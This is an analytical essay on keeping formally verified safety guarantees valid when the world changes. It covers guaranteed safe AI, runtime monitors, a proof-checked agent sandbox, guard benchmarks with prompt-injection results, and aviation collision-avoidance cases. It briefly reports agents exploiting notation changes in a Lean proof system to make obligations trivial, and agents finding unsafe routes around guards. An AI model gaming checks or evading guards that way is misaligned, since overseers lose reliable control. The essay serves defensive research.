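The remark is part of their argument against relying on tests. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without a test driver stepping in. If other drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, that record no longer gives the failure rate. A world model of those drivers would fail for the same reason, unless it had allowed for aggression from the start, but its assumption about how they drive would at least be written down. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a world model to specify where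 each part applies and how uncertain it is, and they want the relevant parts to be checkable while the system runs.

They also suggest a runtime monitor that looks for signs of an inaccurate model and disables the AI if it finds any. Switching off a car's controller at speed is unsafe, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. In their self-driving example, the full specification applies only in the scenarios the world model describes. Outside those scenarios, the backup maintains a smaller core specification, and its own world model assumes less about the surroundings.

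The proof's conclusion applies only if its assumptions hold, and the monitor checks whether they do. Some critics see a contradiction in this, since a real guarantee would make a monitor unnecessary. That is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but a weaker one to the design.

An operator could also approve the AI for a limited period. If the AI doesn't pass verification again by the end of it, operations shut down or move to a safe mode. A short period also makes the proof easier, because it has to cover less time. But renewal protects against staleness only if somebody re-examines the model. On the smooth floor, a verifier that repeated the old proof with the old braking figure would renew the robot's approval every time. Dalrymple and colleagues don't specify who would compare the model with the world at each renewal, or how.

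Other parts of the case for guaranteed safe AI depend on specifications and verification methods staying the same. Its proponents claim that once people have found satisfactory specifications and good verification methods, checking each new AI system should take little work. They also hope that states or companies that distrust each other could rely on proofs against a specification that all of them can inspect. Every revision reduces the work saved, and revising a shared specification presumably means negotiating again.

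A new AI system can even make the specification it is checked against inadequate. Harm is hard to define, so engineers use measurable proxies for it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once an AI optimises against it, which is a form of Goodhart's law. A specification could therefore be adequate for the plans that this year's model finds but not for those that next year's finds, even if the floor, the brakes and the company's wishes stay the same.

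### Fixed physics or shifting theories

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) choose the laws of physics as their fixed point because those laws cannot change. They want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that provably meets requirements set by humans, and they argue that this is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI.

The plan Dalrymple and colleagues describe starts with simple *provably compliant systems*: sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof from physics that it meets its specification. Each also follows a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers then combine these modules into larger systems, whose proofs build on those of their parts. The aim is to prevent attackers from breaking formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware, as they have done before, much as heating memory chips defeated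 Java's safety checks. Possible products include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place or that enforce a time-limited approval by stopping after a set time.

Physics is a good fixed point, because present theories are extremely reliable in everyday conditions, and the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. But physical laws don't specify which objects are present. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect physical model would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since this depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. Omohundro gives a similar case in the online discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 list of projects. Mechanical engineers have sound models of steel beams, but an adversary can invalidate those models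 by tampering with the beams' manufacture. The laws of elasticity still hold for the altered beams, just as the laws of friction still held for the smooth floor.

The list of projects still to be done includes creating processes for updating world models and safety specifications over time.

Tegmark has since shifted his emphasis towards software. In *Provably Safe AI*, a November 2025 talk, Tegmark (2025) recommends *vericoding*, in which a neural network writes a program together with a proof that it is correct, and people deploy the program instead of the network. The success rate was 82 per cent in the verification language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, and Tegmark's team was applying the method to the messaging app Signal. This fixes more than the original plan did, because a network in use might adapt to new circumstances, for better or worse, while a vericoded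 program follows its specification exactly until somebody writes another.

Bengio's proposal takes nearly the opposite course. In the account that Dalrymple and colleagues give of it, the system never commits itself to one world model. It keeps many candidate theories T and weighs them by how well they explain the data D, using Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

The exact calculation is far too large for any computer, so a neural network learns to approximate it and to sample theories in proportion to their weight. Training can continue while the system is in use. More computation brings the approximation closer to the correct weights for the data so far.

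In the warehouse, one candidate theory might be that someone has just laid a smooth floor. Suppose the system gives this theory a one in a million chance of being true, and a weak stop is 100 times more likely if it is. One weak stop raises the chance to about one in 10,000, and four raise it to 99 per cent. A verifier that blocks any move with more than a one in 100,000 chance of a collision will start requiring longer gaps after the first weak stop, but that may be too late if the first weak stop happens in front of the shelf.

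This scheme also fixes the range of theories the system can consider. Suppose that under every candidate theory, the floor has always been as it is now. Then each of the 10,000 good stops on record counts against a smooth floor as heavily as each weak stop counts for it, so the system would need about 10,000 weak stops before it favored a smooth floor. Continuing inference can handle change only if at least one candidate theory includes it. It also gives up some certainty, because the verifier no longer has a finished proof to check. It has only an estimate that improves with computation, and more computation cannot make up for data nobody has collected.

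### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much for AI. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that the three-part framework hasn't solved the safety problem, "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work directly on the threats, asking what could go wrong and why. The 2025 essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, by someone who works on such methods, concedes the same gap between model and world, which Smith had pointed out in 1985.

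Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this. Every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, they argue, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it doesn't show that a good enough model is possible. For that they have another argument: AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if the world is predictable enough for such plans, it is predictable enough to model. Here the inference is shakier. An attacker needs one plan that works, while a verifier's model has to cover every plan it might approve. The AI's own model of the world can also be opaque and change from hour to hour, whereas people are supposed to be able to audit the verifier's. (They add that a model can include its own chance of error, which then weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount.)

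The two sides disagree most about the example of DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that building a machine that could prove a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics add that even a perfect theory would need starting data about the human body that nobody can collect. These objections count against the more ambitious of two ideas from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI that verifies for any given sequence that the risk of harmful use is below a set bound. The more modest idea, a machine that cannot make certain known pathogens, requires only a list of those pathogens and a proof that the machine cannot make them.

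Using a list means the science no longer has to be complete, but someone has to keep the list current. If it names forbidden sequences, the machine will accept each newly discovered pathogen until someone adds it. If it names permitted sequences, the machine will block the new pathogen along with a lot of harmless new research, and the main remaining danger is that a sequence already on the list turns out to be harmful.

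Defenders of the framework also reply that critics confuse modelling with simulation. Omohundro, in the discussion with Goldhaber and Omohundro's readers, says the aim is only to put bounds on what a system can do. For viruses, defenders have sketched a check on whether any viral protein could help the virus through the surface of a human cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone, whatever else is unknown about the body. Such a check would reject some useful gene therapies, because overapproximation usually rules out some acceptable cases. Passing the check would also not prove a sequence safe, since a sequence can do harm without infecting anybody, for instance by coding for a toxin.

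Critics reply that in open domains the bounds become too wide to be useful. Omohundro illustrates the problem with x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The simplest interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. (The eBPF verifier made the same mistake with the two records when it lost the information that one number depended on the other.) Better methods keep track of such links, and Omohundro expects AI theorem provers to get very good at this. Another participant replied that tracking all the links takes exponential time, and that the method would be cripplingly uncompetitive if every potentially dangerous use of AI had to go through it.

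Faster provers can tighten a bound that is loose because of crude arithmetic, but not one that is loose because the world really does allow a wide range of outcomes. A reader might do almost anything after seeing a chatbot's message, so a verifier with a sound model of readers would block every message. Hatfield-Dodds sets a similar exercise for a biology lab, asking for a world model and specification that block the unsafe outcomes without also blocking valuable research.

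Some defenders accept this limit and recommend the approach for fields that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. Critics answer that the case for urgency usually rests on general AI systems in open settings, where the framework isn't feasible. Both sides expect useful proofs about well-understood systems, but not a sound, useful model of human conversation. They disagree about how many of the cases in between are feasible, and arguments alone won't settle that.

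### The lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's projects include a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a compact test of the whole approach and offered to bet on it. A co-author of the 2024 framework took the bet, staking $1,000 against $10,000.

Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the proof doesn't show that the lock resists mechanical picking, or if nobody has made at least three consistent copies. The design must also support at least a thousand different keys, so that it is practical. If the lock exists by the end of 2026, experts with access to the design have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds, and the other side wins if credible attempts fail. If no credible expert tries, both sides give half their stakes to charity.

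In a later comment, the taker did not concede but put the chance of winning below 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. The break-even point at those stakes is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. As of early December 2026 there is no sign of a verified lock, and Hatfield-Dodds looks likely to win at the first deadline. That result would be evidence of how much effort people have put into proofs about physical objects, and some evidence of how hard such proofs are. If nobody seriously tried, it would be weak evidence about whether the lock is possible.

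We learn more about staleness from the discussion of terms than from the likely result. One reader asked whether "picking" would include using a custom device that does something no locksmith has thought of. Another imagined an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. Omohundro agreed that any security proof is relative to a specified class of attackers. He suggested separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that no tool could learn the right pattern by feel. A proof against today's tools would go stale with the next invention, but a proof that no information can be obtained through the keyhole would also cover tools that don't exist yet. That requires a wide model of possible attacks, which the change to the lock's design makes practical.

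### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple designed the programme. The aim in its first thesis, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

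In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for the work. General models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple now thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme would instead extend its modelling and proof tools, which had been aimed at controlling physical systems, to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Such work was expected to produce results sooner because feedback comes much faster in information technology.

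The agency then dropped a planned funding call for *cyber-physical* applications, in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA had originally planned to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. That assumption had turned out to be wrong as AI progressed. Projects already under way were to run to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 framework, took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

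The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, dates from May 2026 and gives two reasons for the new course. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training models to building tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. Neither reason is that models of physical systems go out of date, and ARIA does not present the change as a judgement on that question. Two of the programme's assumptions about the world did go out of date within two years of its first thesis, though they were part of a funding plan rather than a proof.

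The new thesis covers change more fully than the 2024 framework did. Ammann wants models, specifications and proofs stored in a form that supports version control, the method programmers use to keep every past state of their code and to merge edits by different people. If two edits conflict, the system should identify the constraint they violate, and it should recheck only what an edit affects. The programme includes designing ways for people and AI to revise models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more, and checking incoming observations against the model while a system runs. Ammann lists verified artefacts that "survive real-world change", as opposed to toy examples and isolated lemmas, among the marks of progress.

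In such a database, the warehouse's braking figure would be a single entry. An engineer who lowered it from 2 to 1 m/s² would see which approvals had depended on it. But the database's guarantees hold only if the proof checker and the axioms are correct, and the braking figure is in effect one of the axioms. Until somebody measures the new floor and updates the figure, the entries will all be consistent with each other even if the figure is out of date. For some scientific models, where causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, which is close to how Smith recommended describing all proofs about programs.

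## What must stay true for proof-checked AI agents to be safe?

An agent that books hotels needs a far smaller world model than one that drives a car or screens DNA. Ciliberto and colleagues apply the guaranteed safe AI framework to agents that can act only through software tools, so the world model has to describe only a few records and services. They also list separate conditions that must hold for the model to fit the world. When the world changes, people can then work out which condition has failed and whether any check inside the verifier could have caught it.

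### From contract to action

Besides the 2,000-euro cap, the family and the travel agency in the example agree that the agency's agent may send the passport only to the consulate and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency earns 300 euros once its agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa.

A *state* s is a set of records, such as the money committed so far, the documents sent and the hotels booked. The contract's clauses form the specification, a condition C(s) that must hold at every moment while the contract runs. Each tool has a routine, the code that pays or books, and a *tool model* D. D(s, s′) means that, according to the model, a call starting in state s could lead to state s′ at some point before it ends. The tool models together make up the world model. They must also allow for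 what other people may do during the call, such as a hotel cancelling a booking. Like any overapproximation, they may include outcomes that never occur.

The verifier is part of a program called the Airlock. It runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the contract's tools are the agent's only way to affect anything outside. A booking goes through four steps:

1. The agent names a tool and an input, and attaches a proof.
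2. The Airlock writes out the statement that the proof has to establish, called the *obligation*. It covers every state that satisfies C and matches what the agent can see. From each such state, the model must allow at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows must satisfy C.
3. The proof checker tests the proof against the obligation.
4. If the proof passes, the Airlock runs the tool's routine on exactly that input, then reads the records again and logs them. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent gets an error message that it can use to try again.

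Without the requirement of at least one outcome, a model that allowed no outcomes for some call would make it trivially true that every outcome satisfies C. The Airlock writes the obligation itself for a similar reason. Agents in another system that accepted Lean proofs had exploited changes of notation, which can turn a hard statement into a trivial one.

For a payment of up to q euros, the obligation reduces to b + q ≤ 2,000, where b is the total reserved so far. The agent may spend 900 euros on the first night and 500 on each of the next two. A fixed rule of at most 600 euros a night would also keep the agent within budget, but it would block the first booking.

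### Coverage, fidelity and adequacy

So far everything concerns records. Let w be the actual situation in the world, including what the payment provider has charged and which rooms the hotels are holding. ρ(w, s) means that the records s describe w correctly. Safe(w) means that the requirement holds in w, for example that the provider has charged no more than 2,000 euros. E(s, s′) means that a call starting from s can really lead to s′, whether or not the model allows it. Ê(w, s, w′, s′) means that a call starting from world w and records s can really lead to world w′ and records s′.

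| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | If E(s, s′), then D(s, s′) | The tool model allows everything that can really happen to the records during a call. |
| Fidelity | If ρ(w, s) and Ê(w, s, w′, s′), then ρ(w′, s′) | Records that describe the world correctly when a call starts go on doing so throughout it. |
| Adequacy | If ρ(w, s) and C(s), then Safe(w) | If correct records satisfy the clauses, the requirement holds in the world. |

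The *world-safety theorem* combines coverage, fidelity and adequacy. Suppose that when a call starts, the records satisfy C and describe the world correctly. The accepted proof establishes that every outcome the model allows satisfies C. By coverage, the records can only move to one of those outcomes, so they still satisfy C. By fidelity, they still describe the world correctly, and by adequacy the world is therefore safe. The next operation starts under the same conditions, so the argument repeats until the contract closes. The theorem also assumes that the checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as designed and starts the contract in a suitable state, and that the agent cannot bypass the Airlock.

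In Jackson's scheme, C plays the role of S, Safe plays the role of R, and coverage and fidelity together play the role of W. Only coverage and fidelity involve change over time. Once the parties have fixed what ρ, C and Safe mean, adequacy is a mathematical claim that no later event can make false. But if a parent loses a job and the family can now afford only 1,500 euros, the old formula for Safe no longer expresses the family's requirement. A contract can also miss the requirement from the start. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine one that includes a flight and a hotel but omits the condition that their dates match.

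### A fee that the tool model omits

Their payment example shows how a condition can fail without any visible sign. For each payment, the Airlock first writes a limit into its own ledger and only then instructs the provider to pay up to that limit. It never deletes or lowers an entry. For payment number j, let r be the limit in the ledger, u the limit that the provider has issued and a the amount that it has actually charged. Then:

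- C: the sum of all r is at most 2,000
- Safe: the sum of all a is at most 2,000
- ρ: for every payment, a ≤ u ≤ r

If every charge is within its ledger entry and the entries total at most 2,000 euros, then the charges also total at most 2,000 euros, which establishes adequacy. Whether u ≤ r holds depends on the Airlock's own code, which someone can verify. Whether a ≤ u holds depends on the provider, which must keep everything it charges for a payment, including fees and repeated attempts, within the limit. This is an environment assumption about a company that neither party controls.

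Suppose the provider keeps to this for the first booking, then starts charging a 3 per cent service fee on top of the limit, and nobody updates the tool model.

| Payment | Ledger entry (€) | Charged (€) | Ledger total (€) | Actual total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First night | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Second night | 500 | 515 | 1,400 | 1,415 |
| Third night | 500 | 515 | 1,900 | 1,930 |
| Airport transfer | 100 | 103 | 2,000 | 2,033 |

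To make the transfer, the agent has to prove that 1,900 + 100 ≤ 2,000. This is true, so the checker accepts the proof. The ledger satisfies the budget clause, but the family has spent 33 euros too much.

Fidelity failed at the second payment, when a charge of 515 euros exceeded its limit of 500. The verifier was stale from then on, although spending did not pass the cap until the fourth payment. Coverage still held, because the ledger gained one new entry per payment, exactly as the model allows. Adequacy also held, since it guarantees safety only when the records are correct. Ciliberto and colleagues give the general form of this diagnosis. If adequacy holds, the world is safe whenever the records are correct and satisfy the clauses. So if the records satisfy the clauses but the world is unsafe, the records are no longer correct.

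No proof check could have revealed the fee. The obligation refers to the records, the tool model and the clauses, but does not contain w. The checker receives the same statement and proof whether or not the provider charges a fee, so it must give the same verdict. Adding a second checker or using a stronger prover would not change this.

The repair is easy once somebody knows about the fee. When a provider may exceed a limit by some tolerance, Ciliberto and colleagues have the routine record the limit plus the tolerance. The ledger would then show at least 1,930 euros for the three nights and another 103 for the transfer. The total would be at least 2,033 euros, so the agent could not prove that it is at most 2,000.

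A different design would have moved the failure elsewhere. If the records included the current account balance, the fee would have shown up there as a change that the model doesn't allow, and coverage would have failed instead. The Airlock could then have noticed, though only after the money had gone. (Relying on receipts alone has its own drawback, because a payment that the provider has accepted but not yet charged would be missing from the total.)

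If the provider had always charged the fee and nobody had read its terms, fidelity would have failed at the first payment and the verifier would have been wrong from the start. Under the theorem, the two cases are the same. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties list every assumption before signing and mark each one as proved, promised by a named party, reduced by a safeguard or accepted as a risk. A promise from the provider would give the family someone to hold responsible for the 33 euros, but Ciliberto and colleagues point out that it does not replace evidence that the provider keeps to its limits.

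### What a booking record means

A record can go out of date if the parties take it as a claim about the present, but not if they take it as a claim about a past event. Suppose a hotel confirms a booking at noon on Monday and the booking is cancelled on Wednesday. The record is still true if it means "the hotel confirmed a booking at noon on Monday", but it is now false if it means "the room is booked", even though its text hasn't changed.

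In the paper's version, each record contains a booking and an expiry time. A record is correct if the booking service issued the confirmation and the hotel holds the room until the expiry time. Suppose the confirmation runs until Friday evening, but the hotel stops holding the room on Wednesday. On Thursday the consulate grants the visa. The agent proves from the records that it has reached its goal, and the Airlock pays the agency 300 euros, even though the family has nowhere to sleep on the trip. Authentication would not have prevented this, because the confirmation was genuine.

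The parties could decide to record only past events. Fidelity would then hold even if the booking were cancelled. But the second part of adequacy requires that reaching the goal in the records means reaching it in the world. The family wants a room, and a record that the hotel confirmed doesn't establish that the hotel is holding one. Choosing the more cautious meaning moves the weak point from fidelity to adequacy, and somebody has to rely on the hotel either way.

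A grant that holds until a stated time, which computer scientists call a *lease*, limits how long anyone has to rely on it. But the agent must also prove that payment starts before the lease runs out. Because time passes between checking the clock and starting the payment, the proof needs an upper limit on the start time that includes this delay.

### Seconds between the check and the action

An agent's record of the world can also go out of date in the short time the agent spends thinking. Programmers call this the *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presented the first study of this problem in agents built on language models. The study included 66 realistic tasks and three countermeasures, which together lowered the rate of such flaws in the agents'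 runs from 12 to 8 per cent.

Web pages are especially prone to changing between an agent's check and its action. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a news site where an advertisement loads a moment after the rest of the page, so an agent that has already chosen where to click hits the advertisement instead. On a shopping page, the price may change while the "confirm" button stays in place, so the agent exceeds a limit it had just checked. They tested ten popular open-source browser agents and found the weakness widespread. It arises because browsers offer no standard way to freeze a page while an agent decides. The paper's remedy monitors the page during planning and cancels the action if something relevant has changed. This cuts the gap between check and action from seconds to about a tenth of a second but does not close it.

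Ciliberto and colleagues instead require the agent to prove that its action is safe despite any change the model allows, rather than that nothing has changed. While the agent works on its proof, the Airlock repeatedly runs a *control step*, which waits briefly, corrects the state or ends the contract, and then reads the records again. Each request states which reading it relies on and its *control window*, the number of control steps, n, that may pass before the action. The proof must cover every state the model allows after up to n steps. If more than n steps pass, the Airlock doesn't run the call.

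One of their examples is an agent that runs cloud computing jobs within a budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the bill stands at 900, the jobs cost at most 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to ten minutes. The clause requires that the bill plus the cost of stopping everything stays within the budget. The agent wants to add a job that costs 1 euro a minute. If each control step takes one minute and the launch itself is instantaneous, the bill after n steps is at most 900 + 2n, and stopping all the jobs would then cost up to 3 × 10 = 30 euros. The agent therefore has to prove

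900 + 2n + 30 ≤ 1,000

which is true for any n up to 35. It can spend half an hour on the proof, and the proof will still apply, although the bill has risen every minute.

The window counts control steps, not minutes. If the computer froze for an hour in the middle of a step, the bill could rise by 120 euros, while the model allows a rise of only 2 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues say that such a system needs either a limit on pauses or a protection that works during them, such as a lease that lapses unless the Airlock renews it. Even in normal operation, a few microseconds pass between operations, and an appendix shows how to include gaps of limited length in the models.

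The window also can't protect the budget against a change that the model rules out. If the cloud company doubled its prices, the bill would rise by 4 euros a minute and coverage would fail. The overspend would still be limited, unlike with the travel fee, because the Airlock rereads the bill at every step. It keeps waiting as long as the bill plus eleven minutes of charges at the old price fits the budget, which means up to a bill of 978 euros. In the worst case, the bill then rises to 982 euros before the next reading and stopping the jobs adds another 40, so the overspend is 22 euros. The travel ledger contains no such reading, so the agent could have kept paying the fee on every later payment.

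Other designs can fail when several actions rely on the same record. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), two operations each pass a budget check based on a record of 9 credits spent. Both go ahead, and spending reaches 11, which exceeds the budget even though each check was correct for the record it used. Waiting for a person's approval lengthens the time between check and action, and other operations may finish in the meantime. The Airlock avoids this by running one call at a time and refusing any request that relies on a reading from before the last call. But the Airlock paper covers only one agent under one contract and leaves agents that share resources to a sequel.

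*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026), a survey, lists only two papers on the check-to-use problem in agents. Several more designs appeared that summer, and most of them repeat the check as late as possible. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) treats an early check as provisional and repeats it when the action takes effect, for instance while a lock keeps the data from changing. *AID-Guard* (2026) checks an agent's authority at three points, and the agent must pass all three. Repeating the check late closes the gap between check and use where the owner of the data can offer a lock or a conditional request, which an ordinary web page cannot.

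Blocking every action whose data has changed would be wasteful, since many changes don't affect the decision. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) describes one system that therefore distinguishes mere version changes from real conflicts and rechecks selectively.

All these methods compare the records at the time of the action with those at the time of the check. For the travel payments, the two are identical. Locking the ledger would have kept it unchanged, but the provider would still have charged its fee.

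### What LEANGUARD tested

Ciliberto and colleagues report no trials with working agents. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) reports numerical results for a related design, which places a guard between a language model and its tools. The guard follows a policy written in Lean. Some rules permit an action, some add requirements and some forbid it. Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. If information that a rule needs is missing or malformed, the guard refuses the tool call.

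Sankar and colleagues proved once, for every possible history, that the program that evaluates the rules matches the rules' formal meaning, so the agent doesn't supply any proofs here. The guard also protects against short-term change. It takes a snapshot of the database for each decision and ties a customer's confirmation to one exact action and one version of the data. It logs an action as under way before running it, so that the agent can't repeat a single-use operation while the result is still unknown.

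They tested five models from Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models worked through 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates the customers. An AI tool had drafted the Lean policy from the benchmark's written policy, and people corrected it by hand. The corrected policy had 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines. Each model did every task without a guard, with a guard that only refused forbidden calls, and with a guard that also explained its refusals.

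| | No guard | Guard | Guard with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran and changed data | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs in which an AI judge saw a breach of the written policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the guard runs only the calls that its policy allows. When the guard gave explanations, the drop in completed tasks was small enough that it could be due to chance. The judge still flagged 88 runs in which the Lean policy had allowed every call. Sankar and colleagues found that the judge was sometimes wrong, for example because it had no information that a customer's phone was abroad. In other runs, the Lean policy had been inadequate from the start because it lacked a requirement in the written policy, such as a limit on how much extra mobile data a customer may buy in total.

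A second benchmark, DTap, measures *prompt injection*, in which an attacker feeds the agent malicious instructions. Direct attacks on the agent succeeded 57.9 per cent of the time without the guard and 5.9 per cent with it. For instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, the rate fell from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent. But the guard in this test gave the agents no permission to change data, so their success at legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The telephone company gives a fairer picture because its legitimate tasks rarely require changes. Success at those tasks stayed at 75 per cent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. In the 289 attacks that still worked across the benchmark, the guard let through no calls that changed data. The harm came from what the agent wrote to the user, which the guard doesn't check.

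None of these tests changed the tools' behaviour or the policy, and Sankar and colleagues state that the reviewed policy stayed fixed for the whole experiment. The guarantee also assumes fidelity, meaning that the software connecting the guard to the database reports the database's contents accurately. The results are good evidence that a guard can enforce a policy with tolerable overhead, but they don't show how well it works after the airline rewrites its cancellation rules.

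Judging from the design, the guard would refuse calls to a new tool, because it would have no permit, and calls with a renamed field, because the field would count as missing. Somebody would soon notice these refusals. Something similar happened by accident in the tests, when 72 calls failed over the precision of prices and the guard blocked them all. It is more dangerous if a field's meaning changes but its format doesn't. If the airline's database began to list fares without taxes, the field would still contain a valid number, and the guard would go on comparing it with the customer's limit.

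The wider evidence on such guards is thin. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that writing the specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of the formal specifications that language models wrote from ordinary language had the right meaning. They also describe an experiment that fits poorly with LEANGUARD's modest downside. The guard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The two experiments used different guards and measures of success, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty. They add that monitoring guarantees cover single steps or short stretches of a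 task, far less than the months over which a fee or policy is likely to change.

### Has anyone tested a guard through a change?

As of early December 2026, no published test seems to keep an agent's guard fixed while the tools' behaviour, their interfaces or the written policy change. The closest work deals with changes that somebody has already entered into the system.

In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) make an agent state the basis for each action, including the policy it relies on, and a server checks these claims against its current records. They wrote 136 scenarios, some with out-of-date evidence, and the server let through none of the 96 that contained a serious contradiction. These scenarios test whether the server follows its own rules, not whether its records are right. If a person has to approve an action, the server is supposed to reload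 the current facts before running it, but Zhu and Wang have not yet evaluated that step.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out a stricter rule. If someone changes the policy, or a relevant part of the observed state changes from outside, the system cancels every authorisation that depended on the old version and suspends the agent. This is a sound response to a change the system can observe, but the provider's fee would not trigger it, because neither the policy nor the ledger would have changed version.

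The missing test would not be hard to build, because τ²-bench already simulates the databases, tools and customers. An experimenter could add a fee to one tool halfway through a run, or tighten a cancellation rule in the written policy, leave the guard unchanged, and count how many of its approvals then break the requirement.

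## What happened when specified and verified physical systems met conditions outside their models?

Nobody seems to have tested how an AI agent's guard performs when its surroundings change, but older systems have met unexpected conditions in service for decades. Engineers had formally verified only some of these systems. They proved the safety software of a driverless Paris metro line correct, and they compared the advice of a new collision avoidance system for aircraft with manoeuvres they had proved safe. The older collision avoidance system had a formal specification but no proof that it prevents collisions. The builders of a Dutch storm surge barrier used formal methods for parts of its control software. The rocket and the airliner described below had no formal proof of the functions that failed.

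### Collision avoidance and its assumptions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, is the last defence when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and calculates from the replies how soon each will be at its closest. At cruising altitude, the pilots get a traffic warning about 48 seconds before that moment and an instruction to climb or descend about 35 seconds before it. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

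Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992), in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems*, used TCAS II to show that people could write a formal requirements specification for a complex industrial system. They worked backwards from existing pseudocode and described the system as state machines with exact conditions for each change of state. Leveson (1998), in *Designing a Requirements Specification Language for Reactive Systems*, recalls that the American regulator and an industry committee liked the language and adopted it for the official specification. That specification is about 400 pages long, according to a lecture slide, *TCAS specification*.

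The specification defines which advice TCAS must give in each situation. It doesn't show that the advice keeps aircraft apart, because that also depends on what the pilots do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists the main conditions for the advice to work in a booklet on TCAS. The other aircraft must report its altitude accurately and must not manoeuvre in a way that defeats the advice, and the pilots must respond as the logic expects. The designers also planned for at most 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 within five nautical miles. This was the highest density they foresaw for the next 20 years, so the assumption should be reviewed by the end of that period.

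One assumption proved wrong soon after airlines began using the system. Studies of radar data had suggested that in 90 per cent of cases an aircraft would need to move less than 300 feet up or down, and so would rarely stray into airspace reserved for others. In service, aircraft often moved much further and disrupted air traffic control. The assumption had been wrong from the start, because the studies estimated only how far aircraft needed to move. This problem was one reason for version 7.0 of the logic.

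Version 7.0 also addressed a problem that arose as aviation authorities reduced the vertical distance between high-flying aircraft from 2,000 to 1,000 feet to make room for more traffic. On these routes, aircraft that slowly passed each other could set off the same warning repeatedly, although nothing was wrong. The old warning rules no longer met one requirement, that TCAS should not bother pilots without good reason.

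### Überlingen

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs a collision that happened while TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, was working as designed. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two workstations. Technicians had switched off the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert for maintenance. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

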